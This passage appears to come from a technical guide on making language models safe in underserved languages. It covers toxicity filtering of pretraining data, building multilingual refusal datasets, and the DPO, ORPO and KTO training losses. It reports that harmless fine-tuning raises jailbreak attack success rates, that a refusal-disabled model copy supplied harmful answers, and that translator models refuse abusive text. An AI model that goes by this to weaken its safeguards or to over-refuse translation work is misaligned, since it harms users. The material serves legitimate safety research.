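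Teuken's training data also included text from outside this pipeline. Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024) report in *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* that they added FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational English web pages, and replaced it with another English collection, DCLM-Baseline, for the last 2 trillion of 6 trillion tokens. Other groups had prepared both datasets, and the perplexity rule is part of OpenGPT-X's own web pipeline, so anyone copying this recipe should check separately how the makers of each dataset dealt with adult content.

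### Trained classifiers and the Apertus filter

A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled. It can recognise abuse that contains no word on a blocklist and, in principle, distinguish a threat from a news report about one. Apertus is the best-documented case among the large public models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues built a separate classifier for it in each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese.

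The team started with a public dataset from the French company PleIAs that rates documents on five kinds of harm: bias about race or origin, about gender or sexuality, about religion and about ability, plus violence and abuse. Toxic examples were scarce, so they counted a document as toxic if it scored above zero on any of the five. For Chinese, they added a set of comments labelled for sexism. They then discarded harmless examples until each language had equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones, and set aside a tenth of the data for checking.

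Next, they used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each language, they trained a two-layer network to predict from the embedding whether a document was toxic. They then scored the web documents in that language and removed the 5 percent with the highest scores.

A small group could build this kind of classifier because XLM-RoBERTa supplies the embeddings without further training and the two-layer network is tiny. The Apertus team has published its classifiers, so other groups can study or adapt them. For a new language, the obstacles are getting labelled examples and good embeddings. If XLM-RoBERTa represents the language poorly, toxic and harmless documents may get similar embeddings, and the two-layer network would struggle to tell them apart.

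The labels also affect what the filter removes. In training, a document with a trace of religious bias counted as toxic, as did one calling for murder. The top 5 percent are therefore the documents the classifier is surest about, which may not be the worst ones. Pornography is not one of the five kinds of harm. The Apertus classifiers and the Teuken perplexity rule are both forms of harmful-content filtering, but they target largely different things.

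#### What happened to the other languages

Among languages other than English, the Apertus team applied quality or toxicity filters only to the 20 with the most text, because the amount of web text falls so quickly after them. Text in the remaining 1,790 or so languages went into training with only the cleaning already done for FineWeb2. The team describes toxicity classifiers for only eight of the 20. The other 12 had a quality filter, which selects structured and informative pages and may also remove some abuse.

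The team exempted code, mathematics and two educational English collections from the English classifier, reasoning that a narrow topic or an educational filter had already cleaned them. One of those collections, FineWeb-Edu, supplied the English web text for the first 5 trillion tokens of training.

Developers had reasons not to filter text in these languages. Filtering out 5 percent of a 5-million-word corpus would remove 250,000 words, and in most of these languages no one had the labelled data to choose which words to remove. But speakers of Twi and Igbo should know that the toxicity filter used on Apertus training data did not cover their languages. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the announcement of the latest version, lists image and audio input, better reasoning and better tool use among the changes, and mentions no change to toxicity filtering.

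#### What a fixed 5 percent cut removes

Removing a fixed percentage of documents is simple, but the percentage may not match the amount of toxic text. Suppose a team removes the 5 percent of its 100,000 documents with the highest toxicity scores, but only 1 percent are toxic. Even a perfect classifier would remove 4,000 harmless documents along with the 1,000 toxic ones. A classifier that found only 600 of the toxic documents would remove 4,400 harmless ones and leave 400 toxic ones behind.

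If 10 percent of a 100,000-document corpus is toxic, a filter that removes 5,000 documents leaves at least half of the toxic ones in place. Removing 5 percent can be exactly right only if 5 percent of the documents are toxic and the classifier is perfect. The same rule can remove too much harmless text in one language and leave too much toxic text in another. The toxic share is likely to differ between languages, since the web text of one may be mostly Bible translations and news, and that of another mostly forum posts.

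A team can estimate the share of toxic documents before choosing how much to remove. If native speakers read 400 random documents and find four toxic ones, the best estimate is 1 percent, with a plausible range of about 0.3 to 2.5 percent. That is imprecise, but enough to rule out removing 5 percent of the documents. The native speakers should also read some documents with toxicity scores just above and below the proposed threshold. If most of those above it are harmless, the threshold is too low.

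### The end of the Perspective API

For most of the past decade, many developers used the Perspective API instead of training their own classifier. This free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gives text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It will work only until 31 December 2026, and new projects already can't use it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company stopped taking requests for access after February 2026 and will not help users move to another tool.

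Most underserved languages lose little directly from the end of Perspective, because it covered only 18 languages. Its record still matters because other classifiers have inherited its data and some of its faults. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found that 29 used it to filter pretraining data.

Those developers relied on a Jigsaw tool built for short comments. It scored only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so abuse further down a web page did not affect the score. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers ran a well-known set of prompts through a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49 percent. A team using the same threshold before and after the change would have kept quite different text.

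Perspective treated languages differently even when it officially supported them. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. German text got higher scores than comparable text in other languages. Within English, Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, writing about LGBTQIA+ people and reclaimed slurs, and an early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Perspective also often missed hatred that relied on background knowledge instead of rude words. Outsiders could measure these errors but couldn't trace their causes, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training data or what instructions the labellers had.

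Perspective has no close replacement for underserved languages. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages. It was trained on Jigsaw's own data and, according to its documentation, rates swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the company can change the underlying model without notice, which was one of the problems with Perspective. Some developers could use open guard models such as Llama Guard, which accept a written definition of harmful content, though their makers built them to check chatbot conversations. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using open models with fixed versions and testing them separately in each language. The Apertus classifiers meet the first of these recommendations for nine languages.

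### Translating into English first

If a language has no toxicity classifier but does have machine translation, a team can translate each document into English and use an English classifier. Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Translate, then Detect*, using text that people had written and labelled in 17 languages, including Amharic and Ukrainian. They compared pipelines by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

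Where the best ready-made classifier had not been trained on the kind of text it was tested on, the best translation pipeline beat it in 13 of 16 languages. Teams with no labelled data are usually in this position. Where a classifier had been trained on that kind of text, translation won in only three of seven languages.

The 13 out of 16 result probably overstates the advantage of translation a little. For each language, the researchers compared the best combination of translation system and English classifier with the best direct classifier. They tried many more combinations than direct classifiers, which gave translation more chances of a good score, and a team without labelled data could not tell which combination was best. When the researchers used the same multilingual classifier on the translated and original text, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, although they could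 again pick the best translation system for each language.

The advantage shrank in languages with less web text and worse translation. This seriously limits the method here, because languages without a classifier usually have poor translation too. Of the 17 languages, only Amharic had fewer than 2 million documents in FineWeb2, with about 280,000. The results can't show how well the method would work in a language with a tenth of Amharic's text.

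#### When the translator refuses or softens the text

The translation system can hide toxic text, because chat models often refuse to translate abuse. If a model replies in polite English that it can't help, and the pipeline passes that reply to the classifier, the classifier will give the worst documents the lowest toxicity scores. Bell and colleagues found refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and reduced them in every language by fine-tuning the model on translation examples. This improved detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more resources, and could make it worse in the others. A dedicated translation system such as NLLB, which Meta built for about 200 languages, is not trained to refuse. In Bell and colleagues' tests, though, the benefit of using such a system depended more on translation quality than the benefit of using a chat model did.

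A translator can also soften an insult instead of refusing to translate it. Many slurs have no English equivalent, and a literal translation may turn one into the name of an animal or a trade. Code-mixed text is even harder to translate because the system has to identify which language each word belongs to. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a method from Ge and colleagues (2025) that preserves toxicity when translating Singlish, Singapore's mixture of English with Chinese, Malay and other languages, but most languages have no such method.

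Translation also takes more compute, because translating a document means generating about as much text as it contains, one token at a time, while a classifier like the one in Apertus needs only an embedding. The tests also used mostly short texts, such as tweets and comments. For a whole web corpus, it would take less compute to translate and score a sample, have native speakers correct the labels, and train a small classifier on the result. Bell and colleagues did not test this, and the classifier could learn any translation errors that the speakers missed. They did find that when Llama 3.1 8B did all the translation, a conventional English classifier was more accurate than the same Llama model acting as judge in six of seven low-resource languages.

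### Whether to filter at all

The older argument against filtering is that toxicity classifiers remove too much text by and about minorities. Welbl and colleagues, who were among the first to filter pretraining data with Perspective, reported this in 2021. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a model trained on the remaining text gets worse at understanding those communities and at writing as they do. If the developers then use the same classifier to test the model, they won't notice the loss. In an underserved language, the text by one dialect group or one minority may amount to a few hundred documents, and a bad filter could remove nearly all of it.

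More recently, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that toxic training text can be useful. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. As the toxic share rose, the models' activations represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts. The base models produced more toxic text, but the researchers could remove the toxicity more easily by shifting the activations during generation, and the models kept more of their general abilities when they did so. The idea resembles the refusal direction described in the previous section, in that a model is easier to steer away from something its activations represent clearly.

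Anyone who downloads an open model's parameters can leave out the shift, just as they can leave out a guard model, and would then have the more toxic base model.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* for dealing with harmful text during pretraining, because they think later safety training only hides what a model has learned. They scored English web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. The same kind of safety training then brought attack success rates close to zero for all the models. The models' rates diverged only after the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics, the sort of training that weakened safeguards in the studies described earlier.

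| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Adding rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6 |
| Adding refusals based on documents scored 4 or 5 | 25.1 |
| Adding texts that explain why such requests are harmful | 20.0 |
| All measures, including warning tags in harmful text | 8.4 |

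The strictest filter, in the second row, gave the worst result, which is evidence against relying on deletion alone. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The gap is only 5 points, so it may matter less than the steady improvement in the rows below, all of which came from adding text. The filter was also far stricter than the one in Apertus, because it removed everything with even a mild harm score. The result therefore doesn't show that a 5 percent cut makes a model less safe.

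The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found drawbacks in training only on clean text. Li and colleagues would keep toxic text in the mixture, while Maini and colleagues would rewrite most of it or mark it with a tag. They also used different measures, and a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Li and colleagues tested how often a model wrote toxic text, and Maini and colleagues tested how often it complied with harmful requests.

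Neither experiment closely matches the situation of a small team adding Hausa or Māori to an existing model. That model has probably already trained on a lot of toxic English, so filtering the new text can't produce the sheltered model in the second row of the table. Filtering can still keep the model from learning local slurs and the sentences they usually appear in. The rewriting that worked so well in English is mostly impractical for these languages. Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, and few underserved languages have an open model that writes well enough to do even a small part of that.

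A small team can copy the practice of scoring text without immediately deleting it. It could remove pages from known adult sites, store a toxicity score with every other document, and have native speakers read the highest-scoring ones before deciding what to delete. The team could still use the scored text if the scores turn out to follow dialect more closely than abuse.

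## Making safety training data in the target language

To teach a model to refuse harmful requests, a team needs examples of both refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. Few underserved languages have such data, so most teams must make their own. They can machine-translate an English dataset, have people correct the translation, generate prompts with a language model, or ask native speakers to write them. These options run roughly from least to most expensive, though generating prompts can take less human time than correcting translations if a team has the computing power.

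### Machine translation

The Hausa study described earlier used a dataset called HausaSafeLM, most of which is uncorrected machine translation. Lemofouet and colleagues started from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection of about 70,000 prompts. Each prompt has two answers, labelled for whether they are safe and which of 19 kinds of harm they involve. The team dropped four kinds of harm, grouped the other 15 under six headings, and kept about 10,000 examples. They ran the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer through Google Translate separately, so that the wording of one could not affect the translation of another. They left 7,000 of the translated examples uncorrected and called these the silver tier.

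One person with a short script can machine-translate English safety data into the target language in a few days. The main danger is that machine translation softens harmful language. A milder word is a small error in most texts, but in safety data the model has to learn to recognise the harmful wording. Suppose an English prompt asks how to frighten a neighbour into leaving his house, and the translation asks how to persuade him to leave. The refusal is now paired with a fairly harmless question, and a model trained on that pair may learn to refuse similar questions. Softening also spoils the rejected answers used in preference optimization. If a threat becomes firm advice, the model is trained to prefer a refusal to an acceptable answer.

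Lemofouet and colleagues report that the silver pairs compared two safe answers of different quality. They think this is why the silver tier helped in supervised fine-tuning but made almost no difference to preference optimization. They don't say whether the English pairs were already like this or whether translation made the rejected answers harmless. Another team could find out, because PKU-SafeRLHF labels each English answer as safe or unsafe. The team could keep only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, then check whether the answers still differ in safety after translation.

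A rough check for softening is to translate the new text back into English, then score it and the original English with the same toxicity classifier. If the score drops sharply, a native speaker should read the example. Translating back can also introduce errors, so speakers should read a random sample too. The toxicity-preserving method for Singlish mentioned in the previous section addresses the same problem, but it may not work as well for a language like Hausa, because Singlish takes much of its vocabulary from English.

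The PLLuM team's experience suggests that a strict reviewer would reject most machine-translated data. Kocoń and colleagues translated English preference datasets into Polish and used two large open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+, to correct the results. Human reviewers kept only about 5 percent of the examples, because problems such as shifts in meaning and unnatural language persisted. Machine translation is generally better for Polish than for Hausa, so a similar review of the silver tier might keep even less. But the Polish team was also writing its own data, so it could be strict.

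A study of Hindi supports keeping fewer and better translations. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, Paul and colleagues (2025) translated preference data with Llama 3.1 405B, which preserved the code, formulas and web addresses that ordinary translation software corrupts. They then scored the translations for quality and discarded the weak ones. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. The Hausa paper instead describes the method as choosing high-risk safety examples to translate, so it is less clear what "selective" means in "selective translation".

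The Hindi result may also be hard to repeat. At two bytes per parameter, the translating model needs 810 gigabytes of memory, more than the combined memory of ten of the Hausa team's GPUs. The approach requires a model that writes the target language well and a reliable way to score its translations. A team working on Twi or Igala might find neither, though both exist for Hindi.

### Post-editing

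Post-editing means a person corrects a machine translation. Lemofouet and colleagues had annotators post-edit the other 3,000 examples in HausaSafeLM, the gold tier, in four passes. The annotators first corrected the grammar and made the Hausa idiomatic. Then they compared the meaning with the original, restoring the harmful intent in the rejected answers and checking that each preferred answer was a refusal. Next they made the text as formal or informal as real users would be. Finally, they replaced Western organisations and situations with realistic local ones. Separate passes make sense because someone fixing grammar can easily miss that a threat has disappeared.

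The paper does not report how many people did the work or how long it took. If the four passes took five minutes per example in total, 3,000 examples would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for one person. A team without that much time could start with the most dangerous material. HausaSafeLM labels 20 percent of its examples as highly sensitive, meaning the content could directly enable real-world harm.

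Even careful editing keeps most of the situations from the English prompts, and some foreign details slip through. One of the study's test prompts asks in Hausa how to steal candles from Bath and Body Works, an American retail chain. The test prompts came from both tiers, so this one may never have reached an editor. A search for foreign brands, currencies and place names would catch many of these details. To check the meaning pass, a second speaker can read a sample of prompts without seeing the English and judge whether each is harmful. If those judgments often differ from the labels, either the editing or the labels need more work.

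### Generating prompts with a language model

Language models can produce far more prompts than people can, but models with good safeguards often refuse to write harmful prompts or even translate them. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid most of these refusals by separating the harmful terms from the rest of the prompt. To build their dataset, MSafeTemp, they start with English seed prompts. Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, replaces the words that make each seed harmful with slots labelled by type. Gemma then translates the resulting template, leaving the slot labels in English, and fills the slots directly in the target language with generic harmful terms, local harmful terms or harmless terms. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judges the results during this process.

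One of the seeds reserved for testing is a request for a message urging students to bully a classmate. Its template has slots for a group, an activity and a person. The table shows German versions with these slots filled, along with a hypothetical harmless version.

| Version | Group | Activity | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| English seed | students | harassment or bullying | a classmate |
| Generic | local football fans | coordinated harassment | the opposing referee |
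| Local | a real far-right movement | a harassment campaign | naturalised citizens, under a derogatory name |
| Harmless | neighbours | a surprise party | a retiring teacher |

A translator would probably have kept the students and the classmate. The local version refers to a movement and an insult that German speakers would recognise. The harmless version has the same structure as the harmful ones, so a model trained on all of them should be less likely to refuse a prompt for its phrasing alone.

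The team took 2,500 seeds from WildGuardMix, a public English safety dataset, and expanded them into 44 languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. Each seed has three templates per language (a main version and two paraphrases), and Gemma filled each template with up to five sets of generic harmful terms. Including the local and harmless versions, this produced about 1.84 million prompts. The prompts from 2,000 of the seeds are for training, and the rest are for testing.

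The dataset is less varied than its size suggests, since each seed has about 740 examples derived from it on average. WildGuardMix labels 2,490 of the 2,500 seeds as adversarial, meaning they were written to get past a model's safeguards, so a team would need to find plainer harmful requests elsewhere.

The method needs almost no annotators, but it needs enough GPUs to run two large models over more than a million prompts. Downloading the finished data is more realistic for a small group, if the data covers its language. Hausa appears only in a separate test portion covering 60 languages, not in the training data.

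#### Faults in the local terms and the judging

To find local terms, Gemma wrote a "cultural card" for each language, listing groups, organisations, events and other sensitive subjects. Neuwinger and colleagues reviewed and edited the cards by hand for a few languages they knew, and another Google model checked the rest. The Swahili card has 19 terms, and five of them account for 77 percent of the local terms in the Swahili training and test prompts. A team can easily find this kind of repetition by counting how often each term appears, but it would have to ask Swahili speakers whether the 19 terms are the right ones.

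The model judges also made mistakes. In earlier versions, a judge sometimes described a prompt as harmful in its reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict. The researchers replaced the overall verdict with separate yes-or-no questions and combined the answers with ordinary code. They also dropped an automatic grammar check after an audit in German found that most of the errors it flagged were not errors and that it sometimes introduced new ones. Teams should be wary of using a model to check grammar in languages such as Yoruba, which models usually handle less well than German.

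Safety experts who spoke the languages natively or fluently checked the data, making 600 judgments in 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91 percent of the harmful labels but only 65 percent of the benign ones, often because a softened or fictional prompt still seemed harmful to them.

Roughly a third of the supposedly harmless prompts may therefore be borderline. Training a model to answer all of them in full could weaken its refusals, and using them for testing would count some reasonable refusals as errors. MSafeTemp partly allows for this by marking a tenth of its benign prompts as ones to answer without giving harmful details. The check had only one or two raters per language, so it can't show where the labels are worst. Before using the data, a team could have two speakers independently label about a hundred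 benign prompts in its own language.

#### RefusEU and agreement between classifiers

To build RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages, Krasnodębska and colleagues asked models to write harmful questions directly. They combined 14 categories of harm from Llama Guard with ten writing styles, and used DeepL to translate their Polish lists and instructions into the other languages. The share of questions that were unsafe depended heavily on the model that wrote them. In a trial, 71 percent of Mistral Small's Slovenian questions were unsafe, compared with 21 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's.

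The team generated more than 100,000 questions per language. They kept a question only if two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, both labelled it unsafe and fastText identified it as being in the target language. For the preferred answers, they instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse and explain why. The rejected answers came from a copy of that model with its refusals disabled. A pair stayed in the dataset only if both guards labelled the refusal safe and at least one labelled the other answer unsafe. This left just over 4,000 pairs per language, about 4 percent of the questions generated.

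Requiring agreement removes many labelling errors, but not the ones that both classifiers make. If a question's harm depends on a Latvian slur that neither classifier recognises, the question drops out of the data. The method therefore favours harms that existing classifiers detect, and a team can't rely on it much in a language that they handle poorly. RefusEU also has no harmless prompts, so a team has to add them from another source.

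The researchers audited 100 examples per language and found that all 1,200 preferred answers were safe and valid refusals. For any one language, this result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. The auditors worked from machine translations, though, which hide bad grammar and odd wording. One Slovak refusal printed in the paper opens with "Omlouvám sa", which mixes the Czech for "I apologise" with the Slovak reflexive pronoun, instead of the usual Slovak "Ospravedlňujem sa". A language-identification tool would probably still classify the answer as Slovak because the rest is mostly Slovak, and an English translation would just read "I'm sorry".

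### Prompts written by native speakers

PLLuM's preference corpus involved the most work by native speakers. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preference corpus has more than 40,000 manually annotated examples and that over 50 people worked on it. Most of the prompts were written by 33 trained annotators. These prompts covered subjects such as Polish history, government services, addiction and stereotypes, and some tried to obtain harmful answers. The rest were localized from English, paraphrased by language models or taken from an existing Polish set of questions.

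The answers came mostly from open language models. The team sometimes told these models to give biased, misleading or unhelpful answers, so that annotators could compare good answers with bad ones. In one task, an annotator ranked four answers to the same prompt. In another, annotators scored single answers from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including safety, fairness and fluency. A third task was a live conversation of four to ten turns, in which the annotator chose the best of three replies at each turn. If none of the answers was acceptable, annotators could write their own.

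Kocoń and colleagues explain that each ranking of four answers in these annotations gives up to six preference pairs, or up to ten if the annotator also writes an answer. The October 2024 version had 57,374 pairs but only 10,985 different prompts, and 8,757 rankings produced 55,067 of the pairs. Published totals for the corpus range from about 40,000 to 100,000 examples, so a team planning similar work should budget by prompts and rankings. If each ranking took ten minutes, the 8,757 rankings alone would take about 1,460 hours.

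Recruiting annotators and checking their work added to the cost. About 40 percent of the annotators were project members, and the team selected the others from 70 applicants with a test that included rating answers and correcting errors. Annotators first labelled 100 examples that experts had already labelled, and only those who agreed closely enough with the experts could continue. Senior annotators spot-checked their work.

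#### English habits in Polish answers

English habits remained in the data despite human annotation, because models trained mainly on English had written many of the preferred answers. In a Polish email, the sentence after the greeting starts with a lowercase letter if the greeting ends in a comma, and no comma follows the closing phrase. Models often follow English conventions instead. They also translate the opening "I hope this message finds you in good health" word for word, which sounds odd in Polish.

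Pęzik and colleagues largely corrected writing errors, such as a comma after an email's closing phrase, by using fewer than 100 well-written emails in supervised fine-tuning, but some of the errors came back after preference optimization. An annotator who ranks four answers with the same fault can still prefer the safest one, and the model then learns the fault along with the refusal. A written style guide would help annotators notice these errors, and a script can check for the more mechanical ones.

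Few groups could repeat PLLuM's work at full scale, but the emails suggest that a small, carefully written set can be useful. A team could have native speakers write a few hundred prompts about harms missing from its translated data, along with refusals that sound natural in the language.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Lemofouet and colleagues removed four kinds of harm from HausaSafeLM: copyright issues, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse. They considered these either specific to the Western world or not salient in the Hausa context. They give no evidence for this, such as a survey of speakers, and the claim is doubtful for at least three of the four.

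A man who asks how to secretly read his wife's messages wants help violating her privacy, whatever language he uses. A treasurer who asks how to hide money taken from a savings group is planning a white-collar crime, although the "economic crime" category the team kept may cover some of these cases. Harm to animals matters wherever people live by herding, and the study's instructions to its model judge list conflict between Fulani herders and farmers as a sensitive subject. Copyright is the easiest omission to defend, since copying a film seldom endangers anyone.

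The study's tests could not have revealed a problem with these omissions, because the 500 harmful test prompts came from the same reduced set of categories. A model could comply with every request to spy on someone and still get a perfect score. RefusEU, in contrast, includes both privacy and intellectual property. Before dropping a category, a team could show 20 or 30 of its prompts to speakers from different backgrounds and ask which ones someone in their community might send.

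Starting from English categories can also leave out local harms. The Hausa team's instructions to its model judge mention extremism related to Boko Haram, false claims about traditional medicine, abuse of religious authority and incitement to electoral violence. But the training prompts came from an English dataset, and only the 3,000 in the gold tier were localized. Lemofouet and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may underrepresent local harms.

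The other projects made different compromises. RefusEU applies the same 14 categories in all 12 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues point out the limitation that every prompt in MSafeTemp inherits the harm label of its English seed, even if a local slur makes the request more serious. PLLuM's developers wrote their own list of prompt types with Polish controversies in mind. That made the corpus more relevant to Poland, but it also let a government-funded consortium decide which subjects were controversial.

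Native speakers also disagree about what is harmful. Hausa speakers, for example, live mainly in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana, under different laws, and do not all share a religion. A team that recruits all its annotators from one university may mistake that group's views for those of the whole language community. A majority vote can similarly label a minority's ordinary questions as harmful. Storing each annotator's label separately, with a short reason, would let the team see where people disagree before it trains a model on one side's answer.

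### Annotators' welfare and pay

All this work requires people to read abusive, sexual and violent text. Post-editing can be worse than reading, because editors who restore the meaning of a softened answer have to write the harmful version themselves. Lemofouet and colleagues used calibration sessions and peer review, and let annotators flag or skip examples. PLLuM's developers sent controversial, toxic and adversarial prompts only to staff with extra training at NASK, a Polish research institute, and gave outside contractors only neutral prompts.

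PLLuM's approach protects most annotators but leaves the unpleasant material to a few. The corpus has about 10,000 controversial or sensitive examples. A group with three Igala speakers couldn't divide the work this way and would have to shorten sessions or collect less data.

Quality rules can also conflict with annotators' welfare. Kocoń and colleagues capped skipping at 5 percent of rating tasks and 40 percent of ranking tasks to stop annotators from avoiding difficult examples. But the 5 percent cap could also discourage them from skipping distressing ones. Counting skips due to distress separately would avoid the conflict.

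Neither the Hausa paper nor the PLLuM team's account of its recruitment reports what annotators earned, so they are little help with budgeting. Hourly pay is safer than payment per example because annotators don't lose money when they skip a prompt or take a break. Teams should also budget for the time spent on training and calibration before annotators produce any usable examples.

### Licences on source data and generated text

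A translation of an English dataset remains subject to the original licence. PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of HausaSafeLM, has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The PLLuM team considered the same dataset and rejected it, partly because it contained text from proprietary models. A university group may be able to use such data for research, but the licence could become a problem later if a company or ministry wanted to build a paid service on the model.

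Kocoń and colleagues rejected Capybara-Preferences, an English preference dataset, because it contains conversations generated by ChatGPT, even though its licence is permissive. UltraFeedback, another permissively licensed English preference dataset, also contains such conversations, so they kept only the parts without ChatGPT answers. Pęzik and colleagues point out that many models' licences restrict the use of their output to develop other models. The PLLuM team generated its own synthetic questions and answers on general knowledge with Mixtral 8x22B, whose licence allows its output to be used this way.

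Neuwinger and colleagues released MSafeTemp under a permissive licence and generated it with models whose terms allow such use. However, they state that the original terms of WildGuardMix and HarmBench, the English datasets that supplied their seeds, still govern the redistribution of derived text. Anyone reusing the prompts needs to check those terms too. The simplest precaution is to record the source, licence and generating model for every example from the start. If a source later proves unusable, the team can remove its examples and retrain without discarding the rest.

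## Training the model to refuse harmful requests

Most projects train the model on their dataset using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimization, or both, in that order. SFT teaches the model to write refusals, and preference optimization teaches it to favour them over harmful answers. Either method can also make the model refuse harmless questions.

### Supervised fine-tuning on refusals

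In SFT, the training software gives the model a prompt with an example answer and checks how much probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. Training lowers this loss:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the answer, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The perplexity formula used for filtering contains the same expression. If the model gives every token of a refusal a probability of 1/20, the loss is about 3.0. If training raises each probability to 1/2, the loss falls to about 0.7.

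Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) computes its loss on every token of the answer, so it teaches correct grammar and natural wording as well as the decision to refuse. This matters most in a language the model writes badly. But SFT trains only on good answers, so the loss doesn't directly penalise harmful ones. If nearly all the examples are refusals, the model can reach a low loss by refusing every request.

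### Preference optimization without a reward model

The older way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model, which scores answers as people would. The main model then writes answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts it so that its answers score higher. A typical setup keeps four models in memory, and the reward model must score text in the target language, which few existing ones do well. Three newer methods (DPO, ORPO and KTO) need no reward model, which is why small groups choose them.

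#### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w and l stand for "win" and "lose"). For each such triple, the loss is:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y after the prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β is a setting, often 0.1, that controls how much a given change in probability counts.

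At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. In the introduction's example, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities grows by a factor of four, so the bracket becomes ln 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.626. For σ to reach 0.9, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for two answers of 50 tokens each, this takes an average change of only about 25 percent per token.

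DPO can make a model less likely to write a good refusal, which matters in underserved languages. Its loss depends on the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's. That ratio grows fourfold if the refusal becomes half as probable and the harmful answer an eighth as probable, so the loss is the same as if the refusal had become four times as probable and the harmful answer had not changed. The probability lost by both answers goes to other text, which may be gibberish. Developers can guard against this by adding a small SFT term for the preferred answer, as Neuwinger and colleagues did.

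#### ORPO and KTO

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) includes the SFT term from the start:

loss = SFT loss on y_w − λ × ln σ( ln( odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ) )

The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The weight of the comparison is λ. If p is 0.5 for the refusal and 0.2 for the harmful answer, their odds are 1 and 0.25, a ratio of four. ORPO needs no frozen copy of the model and can combine SFT and preference training in one stage. The PLLuM team chose ORPO for its Polish chat models, although the team had already run a separate SFT stage.

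DPO and ORPO both need pairs of answers to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single answers labelled good or bad:

loss for a good answer = λ_D × [1 − σ( β × (r − z₀) )]

loss for a bad answer = λ_U × [1 − σ( β × (z₀ − r) )]

Here r is ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the change in the answer's log-probability relative to the frozen copy. z₀ estimates how far the model has drifted from that copy overall, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good and bad answers, respectively. KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO compares each answer's r with z₀, which serves as the reference point, so a team can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or helpful answers to ordinary questions, without writing a worse alternative to each one.

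### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, described in the introduction, freezes the model's own parameters and trains an adapter made of pairs of thin grids of numbers. This mainly saves memory. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter because the software also stores gradients, a high-precision copy of the parameters and two running averages. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 112 gigabytes before it processes any text. With low-rank adaptation, the frozen parameters take 2 bytes each, or 14 gigabytes in total, and an adapter of 10 million parameters adds only 0.16 gigabytes.

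DPO and KTO save more memory, because the software can switch the adapter off to get the frozen copy's probabilities instead of storing a second model. If the SFT stage also used an adapter, the team has to merge it into the main parameters before starting a new one. Otherwise the frozen copy will be the original model, without the SFT.

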